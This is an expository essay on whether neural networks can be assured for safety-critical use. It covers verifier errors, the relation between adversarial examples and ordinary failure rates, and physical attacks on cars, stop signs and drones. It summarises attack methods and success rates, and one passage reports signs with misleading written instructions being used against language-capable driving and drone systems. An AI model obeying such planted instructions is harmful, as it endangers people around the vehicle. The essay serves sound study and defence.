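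Anyone who accepts a proof about a network currently has to trust the program that produced it, and some of these verifiers have bugs. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven ranked tools gave wrong answers or reported a counterexample without supplying it. One of them did so 55 times, though it relies on sampling and its author does not present its "proofs" as sound. The organisers also found inputs that violated a requirement on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. Katz and colleagues had also acknowledged that they could not guarantee their solver's results because of rounding errors. The competition now includes problems with known answers, and its organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

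### The specification problem

Better verifiers would still need a statement to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write one in feet and radians, and they had the lookup table to compare with. Engineers working on a camera network have neither. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) note in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match what a person sees. If engineers could specify which images show a pedestrian, they would be a long way towards writing a conventional program for the task and would have much less need of a network.

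Huang and colleagues instead test a property that people can write down. They choose a region around one image, small enough that a person would give every image in it the same label, and try to prove that the network also gives them all the same label. A successful proof establishes that the network is robust in that region, but a person still has to look at the original image to check that the label is right. If the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, the same method can correctly prove that it gives the label "lamp post" to every image in the region.

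Each such proof also concerns one image. In the 2025 competition, the traffic-sign problems consisted of 45 questions about three networks, with three photographs for each network and five sizes of change. A car on the road will encounter images that nobody has collected in advance. It could compute a Lipschitz radius for each new frame, and a guard might use that number, but a large radius shows only that small changes to the frame would not change the label, which could still be wrong.

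Some researchers avoid the problem by replacing the camera with an image generator. One set of networks in the competition joins such a generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a picture that a camera might see. The second network estimates the distance from that picture. Because the true distance is an input, engineers can define a correct answer as an estimate within a small margin of it, and a verifier can try to prove that the network answers correctly for a whole range of scenes. The proof covers every picture that the generator can draw from those inputs. It does not establish that real roads look like the generator's pictures, so engineers have to judge that by comparing the two.

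## What adversarial examples say about ordinary failures

Proofs and attacks are both ways to find out whether any input in a given region makes a network fail. Someone who has to approve a car or an aircraft needs to know how often such inputs turn up in use. Much of the disagreement about adversarial examples comes from confusing whether these inputs exist with how often they occur.

### Existence and frequency

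Adversarial vulnerability and the rate of ordinary errors both depend on the set of inputs that the network labels wrongly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls this the error set, E. The distance from an image x to the nearest member of E measures how small a change can cause an error. The probability that a randomly disturbed copy of x falls in E measures how often errors happen. E can come very close to x and still take up almost none of the space around it.

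Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write the second measure as a probability, which they call probabilistic robustness:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution.

Robustness in the usual sense requires the network to give the correct label for every perturbation up to a given size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the probabilistic version as robustness to most perturbations rather than all, and compares it with methods in control theory. The result depends on the distribution of perturbations, and a safety engineer would want the one the system encounters in use.

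The digit experiments of 2013 show how much the error from searched perturbations can differ from the error under random noise. Searched perturbations of about 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues measured an error of about 2.1% on unaltered test images, and noise of 0.1 raised it only to about 2.7%, or roughly one extra image in 150.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, got a similar result on photographs. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network on each. For each image they could attack, they found the smallest successful attack, then tried 2,000 random perturbations at one, two, five and ten times its length. Even at ten times the length, the random perturbations mostly failed to change the label, although they made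 the aeroplane in one published picture hard for a person to see.

Their explanation uses two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, one for each class, with centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in a ball are about as far from the boundary as its centre is, which is ε. A push only slightly longer than ε will therefore change the label of almost any point, if it goes straight towards the boundary. A random push spends almost none of its length in that one direction. If the points are spread evenly through the balls and the push is drawn at random from a ball of radius δ, the probability that it produces a wrong label is at most

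(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

If ε is 0.05 and n is 150,528, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a well-aimed push of length 0.1 changes the classification of practically every point. Random pushes with δ = 2.5 are nearly all about 25 times as long, but they change the classification less than once in four million attempts.

The model has the same limitation as the earlier example of a sphere divided at its equator, because a well-aimed push also changes the correct answer. It explains why random noise misses a nearby boundary but not why a trained network puts its boundary in the wrong place.

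### From distance to failure rate

Ford and colleagues give an exact relation between the two measures for a flat boundary. Take an image at distance d from the boundary and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. If the list of numbers u gives that direction and has length 1, this part is

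u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … + uₙδₙ.

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Its variance here is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. The noise therefore moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The image crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Solving for d gives

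d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 if the error rate is 1%, and 0.60 if it is one in a billion. The length of the noise, however, grows with the number of values in the image, n. It is typically σ√n, or 39 for an image with 150,528 values. A network that fails on one noisy image in a billion can therefore have an error 65 times closer to the original image than the noisy images it almost always handles correctly. Spread over the whole image, a change of length 0.60 averages less than half a brightness level per value, which nobody would notice.

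The formula also works in the other direction. The table keeps the nearest error at 0.60 and varies the noise.

| Noise per pixel value (σ) | Typical length of the noise | Failure rate with the nearest error at 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 19 | about 2 in 10³³ |
| 0.1 | 39 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.2 | 78 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.3 | 116 | 1 in 44 |

The distance to the nearest error is not enough to work out a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how noisy the input is. Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 makes failures more than a million times as frequent, so the same network could be extremely reliable with a good camera and useless with a poor one.

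Ford and colleagues found that the formula describes several trained networks fairly well at an error rate of 1%, even though their boundaries are not flat. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most images came close to the relation for a flat boundary.

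In one case, adding noise of 0.08 to a panda image made a network label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary between the two labels were flat, the nearest image labeled "miniature poodle" would be 0.246 away from the original, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to aim for any wrong label found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If that boundary were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so either it does or the boundary there is far from flat.

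Agreement at 1% also does not guarantee agreement at one in a billion, and the 2013 digit results are a reason for caution. For the network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average adversarial distortion of 0.058 corresponds to a length of 1.6. With noise of 0.3, the formula predicts about three errors in 100 million, but the network mislabelled 5% of the noisy training images. One likely reason is that some images lie much closer to a boundary than average, and these produce most of the failures. Noise this large also reaches places where the boundary may have a different shape. The calculation shows that a network can have errors close by and still fail very rarely, but it gives no reason to think that a particular network fails that rarely.

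The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption about shape, though it concerns the noisy copies rather than the original image. If a share μ of the noisy copies fall in the error set, with 0 < μ < ½, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and it reaches that maximum when the error set has a flat boundary.

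This is a problem for anyone who would accept a network only if it had no close errors. The strictest target so far, from the discussion of testing, was 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. If a component failed exactly that often in noise of 0.1, half of its noisy images would still lie within 0.78 of an error. Only a component that never failed in such noise could avoid this.

Engineers can also use the theorem to turn a worst-case analysis into evidence about how often a network fails. If at least half of the noisy copies have no error within a distance r, the failure rate in that noise is at most Φ(−r/σ). A certificate can establish that distance, but an attack cannot, because it may miss a closer error. Suppose an engineer draws ten noisy copies of an image at random and certifies that each keeps the correct label for all changes up to 0.60. If fewer than half of all copies had this property,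 ten out of ten would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. The ten certificates would therefore be good evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take billions of random tests to show directly. The result would cover only normally distributed noise of that size around that one image.

### Ordinary disturbances that do cause failures

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, whose 2019 letter argued against mission-critical machine learning, had better evidence about ordinary failures than most critics. They tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with random disturbances, without searching for harmful ones. They took 1,000 frames of laser-range (LiDAR) data from real scenes, each normally containing more than 100,000 points, and added ten points to each frame at random positions outside the drivable area. The software detected fewer obstacles on the road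 than before in 27 of the 1,000 frames. With 100 extra points it detected fewer in 121 frames, and with 1,000 extra points in 335.

A few stray points beside the road should never make an obstacle on the road disappear, so a lower obstacle count shows that something is wrong, even if no one knows which obstacles were really there.

Zhou and Sun later found that a single one of the ten points was enough to reproduce 24 of the 27 failures, and two points were enough for the other three. The tests had placed 10,000 points in all, and 24 of them are known to have been enough alone, which suggests that a random point causes a failure very roughly one time in 400. If points acted independently at that rate, adding 1,000 to each frame would cause failures in about 90% of frames, but only 33.5% failed. The failures are probably concentrated in certain frames, perhaps those with an obstacle that the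 software barely detected even without the added points.

Unlike an adversarial example, this result is a measured frequency. Allowing for chance in a sample of 1,000, the rate for ten points is probably between 1.8% and 3.9%, which designers should take seriously.

That figure still does not measure how often an Apollo car misses obstacles. Real dust, insects and sensor noise may produce stray points less often, or in different places. Zhou and Sun also left out the software that tracks obstacles from one frame to the next, which might make up for an obstacle missed in a single frame.

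The Apollo team attributed the failures to the trained network, but it isn't certain that the network caused them. According to Baidu's description, a filter removes points outside the drivable area before the network receives the data. If the filter had removed every trace of the extra points, they could not have changed the result, so it seems to have let some of their effect through.

Ford and colleagues found a similar failure with photographs. They trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and then tested it on very noisy ones. It labelled 57% of them correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when the noisy images came from compressed files, though people can hardly see the difference. The network labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" after it. Nobody had searched for a harmful change; the compression was the ordinary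 kind used for storing photographs.

Making a network more robust against attacks often helps with random perturbations too, but not always. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks trained by 13 methods and found that adversarial training usually protected against random perturbations better than methods designed for that purpose. Training on random noise protects less reliably against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found that it reduced vulnerability only a little and greatly lowered accuracy.

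Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a CIFAR-10 network classify noisy and blurry images. But on images with the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained network labelled only 55.3% correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. They also examined a digit network that adversarial training had made much more resistant to small perturbations but no better at handling random noise. A greater distance to the nearest error therefore suggests that a network will handle some ordinary disturbances better, but it can be misleading about others.

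### Whether attacks put a bound on the failure rate

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, go directly from attacks to safety standards. They tested a small digit network and a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. They combined these with many published defences and used eight kinds of attack, each on 100 images. They define the failure rate as

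wrong labels ÷ seconds of computation.

Under attack, the failure rate came to roughly 0.1 per second for digits and 100 per second for CIFAR-10. The strictest level in the standards they cite allows fewer than 10⁻¹² failures per second for equipment in continuous operation. They conclude that every ResNet configuration they tested falls far short of any reasonable safety standard.

They present the rate under attack as an estimated upper bound on the rate in adverse but ordinary conditions. Dust, lens flare or a failing sensor might happen to produce an adversarial pattern, they argue, so attacks show how bad things could get. Three rates need to be kept apart here, all for disturbances up to the same size and all counted per image:

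- F, the share of images on which ordinary disturbances cause errors
- A, the share on which an attack finds an error
- W, the share on which an error exists at all

F cannot exceed W, because a disturbance can't cause an error where none exists. A cannot exceed W either, but it may be lower because an attack can miss errors, so F can still exceed A. A is usually much larger than F, as it was for the digits, but this has to be checked by measurement. Snow or a dirty lens may also change an image by far more than the attacks were allowed to, and none of the three rates covers that case.

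Even a valid upper bound would not support the conclusion. A high upper bound on a failure rate means only that nobody has yet shown the rate to be low, and the actual rate could still be almost zero. Meyers and colleagues partly concede this, writing that not every possible noise pattern increases the error, that the true rate lies between the ordinary test result and the result under attack, and that their attacks may not be the strongest possible.

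Dividing by computing time is also a problem because slowing a network down improves its score. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the same network makes more mistakes per second on a faster computer, although a car's camera delivers the same number of frames either way. They also report that much of the defences' apparent benefit came from extra computing time rather than better accuracy.

The method also cannot spare developers the enormous test sets that very low failure rates require, although its proponents hope it will. If every attack had failed on all 100 images, a tester could be 95% confident only that attacks succeed on fewer than 3% of images. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad network, but it could never show that a good one meets a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per second.

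Their better argument does not depend on adversarial examples. Their lower estimate, from unaltered test images, is about 10⁻⁴ failures per second, which is 100 million times the rate the standard allows. They seem to have taken it from test accuracies of 99.96% and 99.83%, which count errors per image rather than per second, but no realistic conversion would close a gap that large. The argument assumes that every wrong label is a dangerous failure and that the network has to meet the standard by itself, which is how they interpret the rules. Both assumptions are about the system around the network, so experiments on the network alone cannot test them.

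### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what an adversarial example adds. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain network fails rarely enough for its task. She then learns that a search has found adversarial examples for it. Call this finding V. Her new odds are

P(safe | V) / P(unsafe | V) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [P(V | safe) / P(V | unsafe)].

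The last fraction determines how much she should change her mind. If V is about as likely for safe networks as for unsafe ones, the fraction is close to 1 and her odds hardly change.

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded for every image and every network they tried, so V is evidently true of nearly all ordinarily trained networks. Suppose it is true of 99% of them, and that 20% of them are safe enough. The 1% without adversarial examples might all be safe, but they would still make up only a twentieth of the safe networks. P(V | safe) is therefore at least 95%, and the engineer's confidence cannot fall below

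(0.20 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 19.2%.

The finding has lowered her confidence by less than one percentage point. A doctor would learn just as little from a symptom that nearly everyone has, healthy or ill.

A critic can reply that 20% is far too high. If only 1% of networks are safe enough, they might be exactly the 1% without adversarial examples, and then V would prove a network unsafe. So the engineer can't rely only on how common V is, and also needs some reason to think that a network that rarely fails would have adversarial examples too.

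By the isoperimetric inequality, a network that ever fails on images with Gaussian noise has errors close to at least half of those noisy images, even if it fails only once in a billion times. P(V | safe), the probability that a safe network is vulnerable, is therefore high if "safe" means failing very rarely rather than never, and "close" means a distance such as 0.60. The inequality is less help when a search finds errors at much smaller distances, which a safe network might not have.

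The distance to a network's errors is therefore more informative than whether they exist. An engineer choosing between two similar networks, one with errors typically at a distance of 0.1 and the other at 1.0, has some reason to expect the second to cope better with noise. She should still test both in fog and poor contrast.

Random tests distinguish safe components from unsafe ones much more clearly. If software lost an obstacle in only one disturbed frame in a million, the chance of seeing 27 losses in 1,000 frames would be practically zero. The Apollo test therefore all but rules out that level of reliability for the tested part of the software when every frame contains ten such points.

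### Evidence against a claim and evidence against a reason

The 2013 discovery still mattered to engineers, even if it is little evidence of how often a given network fails. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new evidence can weaken a belief. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the grounds for it are bad.

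Suppose someone believes that a wall is red because it looks red. Testimony from a reliable witness who painted it white last week would rebut the belief. Discovering that a red lamp is shining on the wall would undercut it, because the wall may still be red but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

The Apollo result is direct evidence against the belief that a driving system's software rarely fails to detect obstacles, provided that the random points resemble what real sensors pick up. An adversarial example mainly weakens the reasons for believing a network is reliable. The 2013 experiments showed that we can't assume a network will label very similar images alike, and they gave some reason to doubt that a network with human-level accuracy must recognise objects by the same features as people do.

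Other grounds survive, since neither random tests under the conditions of actual use nor proofs that cover a region rely on those assumptions.

An undercutting defeater can be enough to stop a project, because assurance requires good grounds for believing a system is safe before it is used. If the developers' only grounds were a good test score and the expectation that similar images get similar labels, the discovery of adversarial examples leaves them without adequate grounds, even if their network would have been safe. The critics are right about these developers, but to rule out every network they would also have to show that no developer can have other adequate grounds.

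Adversarial examples are a reason to examine random tests more carefully. A test result applies to the conditions under which the tester collected the images, and when errors lie close to the test images, a small change in those conditions can greatly change the failure rate. On the flat-boundary formula, a failure rate of one in a billion measured in noise of 0.1 would rise to one in 740 if the noise on the road were 0.2. Compressing the ImageNet files caused a large loss of accuracy, and a tester might not even have recorded the compression. Developers who rely on random tests therefore need to check details that would matter less for a more robust component, such as the camera model, the file format and the wear on the lens. They also need to know whether anyone has a motive to search for errors, because a random sample of ordinary driving contains no inputs that an attacker has chosen.

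## Deliberate attacks on systems in the world

Attackers look for inputs that cause failures rather than drawing them from the operational profile. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, looks for an input that makes it do so, however rare, and puts it at the roadside.

Suppose that a component fails on a share F of ordinary inputs, that an attacker is at work in a share a of all encounters, and that an attack succeeds with probability S. The overall failure rate is then

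(1 − a) × F + a × S.

If F is one in a billion, S is one half and a is one in a million, the overall rate is about one in two million, or about 500 times F. Lowering F further would make almost no difference. Random tests don't measure a, which depends on people's motives, or S, which depends on what attackers know and can reach.

The formula also shows when a robust network is worth its lower ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network is about six points less accurate on unaltered images than the most accurate one (93.68% against 99.50%). Under attack, the robust network is still 73.71% accurate, while the other's accuracy would probably fall to about zero. In that case, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 7.3% of the images come from an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues,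 2018) reproduces a similar comparison with a threshold of 7.1%. Such thresholds count all mistakes equally, but an attacker will choose the most harmful ones.

### What attackers know and can touch

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want one particular wrong label or any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker who cannot submit inputs can still make a pattern for a different network and hope that it transfers, as the digit examples of 2013 sometimes did.

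Gilmer and colleagues also classify attackers by what they are free to present:

| What the attacker may present | Example |
| --- | --- |
| An invisible change to an input that someone else chose | No convincing example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
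| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Most research on defences assumes the attacker in the top row, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product for that attacker to attack. Defences that work against that attacker may give no protection against the others. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit network that had best withstood small changes, and its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered the image backgrounds freely, although every digit remained easy to read.

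Physical attacks mostly use patterns that people can see but would ignore. These still count as adversarial examples here because they don't change what a person recognizes, such as when someone puts stickers on a stop sign.

### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether adversarial patterns on road signs could work against a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that they would mostly fail, because a pattern that works at one distance produces different pixels at another. An approaching car would therefore misread the sign in only a few frames and read it correctly in most.

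Lu and colleagues printed altered and unaltered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a standard detector (a network that finds objects in a whole scene) found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect, but the detector was also missing most of the unaltered signs. In one test on a classifier, the attack worked better from farther away. The attacks were not designed to work at several distances, and Lu and colleagues asked whether such attacks could be made.

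Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers to make a classifier misidentify a stop sign. With the stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 laboratory positions, from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour.

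The attackers had considerable advantages. They had built the classifier, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the share of pictures labelled "speed limit 45" fell to about 70%, although 90% were still mislabelled.

A car needs a detector, which finds signs within a whole scene, because its camera images aren't cropped around each sign. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* challenged the claim that such signs threaten cars. That December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, though the attacks needed large changes to the images or objects. A moving camera therefore makes an attack harder, but not impossible.

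### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A self-driving car tracks objects over many frames, plans a path and then brakes or steers, and any of these stages may compensate for an error in a single frame. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how five pairings of published attacks and detectors performed on a real road, then fed those detection rates into a simulated driving system. The attacks' average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5% to 71%, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

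The 71% figure is misleading because it is an average over nine ranges of distance, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. Those five ranges account for more than three quarters of the figure. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The attack has to work before the car must brake, which at 30 miles an hour was about 15 metres from the sign. Just before that point, another of the detectors still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker had already registered it. The stages after detection protected the car only against attacks designed without them in mind. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the whole driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since it started at zero).

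If a car remembers any sign it has seen, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and making it see a sign that isn't there becomes easier. Suppose the car passes through nine stretches of road before a sign, and an attack works in each with probability s, independently of the others. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed in all nine stretches, which has probability s⁹. An attacker who wants the car to see a nonexistent sign needs only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)⁹.

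| Success in each stretch | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in a billion | 61% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 39% | practically 100% |

Real stretches are not independent, so the exact figures mean little. But a feature that protects against one attack can make another easier, and a designer has to consider both attacks.

Recent experiments have tested attacks on research driving systems. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern for a vehicle that shifts its apparent position by up to 0.70 metres. This small shift made two driving pipelines brake hard in 55% and 62% of cases on average. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies attacks in which one of a group of cars sharing sensor data sends false data. Some attacks got through the stages that detect vehicles and predict their movements,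 but the planner's safety margins stopped them. Another attack failed because the tracker smoothed out the disturbance.

### Tests on products for sale

Manufacturers, unlike researchers, keep their systems closed to inspection, so an attacker who has not reverse-engineered the product has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Other claims followed, each for one model of car.

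Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They reproduced three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and prepared each on two research networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

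Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. One attack had fooled a commercial car in its own paper but worked on none of these four. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. One of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred between research networks less than 20% of the time. So an attack's poor result on research networks doesn't guarantee that a product is safe from it either.

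With only three runs per combination, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The overall result, 84 failed runs out of 90, is much more certain. All the runs took place in sunshine at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. Success meant only that the car did not display the sign, which a human driver could still see.

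Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains many of the attacks' failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second. When the team rescored published attacks to allow for this, some with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the manufacturers' networks and the research networks probably matter too.

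Some drones that follow a person at a fixed distance have proved easier to fool. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked them using an umbrella with a printed pattern. When the person opens the umbrella, the drone comes closer, as if the person were moving away. In tests where someone carried the drone by hand, the best umbrellas succeeded every time against tracking networks that the team knew fully. The team then made ten flights with each of three commercial drones whose software they did not know.

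| Drone | Came within 9 m, the range of a net gun | Crashed into the umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | not applicable (starts at about 2 m) | 60% |
| HoverAir | not applicable (starts at about 2 m) | 80% |

Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. With ten flights each, a measured rate of 60% is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack a check on the tracker's state that the more advanced model has. If so, the rest of the system determined whether a drone crashed or only came too close.

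Other 2026 experiments attacked research models on physical hardware. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns shown on a phone screen controlled the steering of a small test platform in both environments tried. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car fooled research detectors 66% to 73% of the time. The rates were higher in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, finds that most evaluations test only individual components. It also finds that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, whereas attacks on radar and laser sensors assume the attacker has inside knowledge.

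Newer systems that understand language have a different kind of weakness, because they may follow written instructions that they see. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs with misleading instructions against drones, driving software and a real robotic vehicle. A person could read such a sign but would not obey it.

The evidence is thinner for medical devices. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models to work out how someone might feed false data to five AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a third of the known security flaws that the tool linked to the devices were wrong matches. The analysis is based on documents, so it identifies possible routes for an attack but does not show that one would succeed on a device in use.

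### Malicious use outside research

People have been fooling classifiers for profit since long before 2013. Gilmer and colleagues describe spammers who misspell suspicious words or put their text into pictures, malware authors who disguise their programs, and pirates who crop a film or record it off a screen. These attackers face real defences every day, and they mostly use crude, visible changes.

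There is much less evidence that criminals use the optimised attacks of the research literature. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) cites a study that found small traces of adversarial inputs to a deployed phishing detector, but none made with a published attack. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients, the calculation behind most research attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on that finding. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world cases and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice.

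None of the malicious cases described here involved a car, an aircraft or a medical device. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because most of these works are about computer security, and an accident investigator could easily mistake an adversarial sticker for graffiti.

### Cheaper attacks and shared software

Criminals may also have little use for adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every network, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in storms, without any attacker. Designers of driverless cars therefore have to plan for missing signs, and a car that can cope with a missing sign will also cope with one that an attacker has hidden from its network.

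They apply the same reasoning to other scenarios. An attacker who has to pass both a camera and a guard would do better with a good disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera. An attacker can also change nothing and wait for an input that the network gets wrong on its own. This is the easiest attack, and many defences against small changes make it more likely to work because they increase ordinary errors.

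The argument is persuasive for hidden signs but incomplete for other attacks. A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, and people are likely to report it. A sign with odd stickers looks normal to human drivers, so it may stay up for months and affect only cars with the vulnerable software. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack gives the attacker more time and better deniability. A car can also be prepared for a missing sign and still react badly to a false one.

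The most serious reply is that an attack on a network can affect many cars. Knocking down a sign affects one junction, whereas every car of a model may run the same network. A pattern that fools one of them will probably fool the rest, and anyone can print copies. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, writes in a passage of the paper giving his own view that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, as well as on how common they are. Engineers who estimate a fleet's accident rate usually assume that the cars will not all meet the same rare input on the same day. An attacker can make that happen, so that the whole fleet fails from a common cause.

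How quickly this could happen depends on how the input reaches the systems. An attacker using stickers would need many copies and many helpers to reach a whole fleet, because each sticker affects only the cars that pass one junction. Gilmer and colleagues discuss sounds in a television advertisement that give commands to voice assistants, and a broadcast like this could reach every home watching at once. Shared software also helps the defender, since a manufacturer who obtains a copy of the pattern can train the network on it and update every car. That works well against a fixed pattern but less well against an attacker who studies each update and makes a new one.

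### Where vulnerability counts against safety

Adversarial vulnerability counts directly against a system's safety when someone has a motive to make it fail and can control what its network receives. A drone that follows people meets both conditions, because the person it follows can control what its camera sees and may have a strong motive to escape it. Anyone can change what a car's network receives on a public road by altering the roadside. Fewer people probably have a motive to do so, but attacks could still cause most failures. The same is true of cars that accept sensor data from strangers' cars.

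Adversarial vulnerability matters much less for a network that reads gauges inside a locked plant. An attacker would first need access to the sensors or wiring, and someone with that access could usually do harm more directly. The rate of ordinary failures is a better guide to the safety of such a system, and adversarial examples matter mainly as a warning that its tests may be inadequate.

Years of safe operation are poor evidence about how an exposed system will fare against attacks. They show that a, the attacker's share of encounters, has been low so far, but a can rise overnight if someone publishes a pattern that works. The system's engineers therefore need evidence about S. This can come from determined attempts to break the complete product, with visible changes allowed, or from a design in which a fooled network cannot cause an accident.

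## Building safety around an untrusted component

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives patient-controlled morphine as an example of using an unverifiable component safely. After major surgery, hospitals let some patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button on an infusion pump when the pain gets bad. Too much of the drug can kill, and nobody can verify the patient, so the designers have to make the pump safe whatever the patient does, for example by having it ignore a second press that comes too soon. The paper also describes a flight control system in which guidance software too complex to certify above Level C steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest level. The system as a whole still has to meet Level A.

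Step 4 of the argument for exclusion would forbid both arrangements because it rules out using an unassured component where failure kills. The counterargument is that engineers may use such a component as long as the safety of the whole system does not depend on it working correctly.

### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby develop this counterargument in a report they revised in June 2025, and they concede most of what the critics claim. They agree that small changes to an input can change a network's output abruptly, that testing alone is not enough, and that nobody understands trained networks well enough to assure them. They add that methods for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to systems such as a self-driving car's object detector. They conclude that engineers should trust the network as little as possible and rely for safety on simpler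 surrounding components that they can assure by conventional methods.

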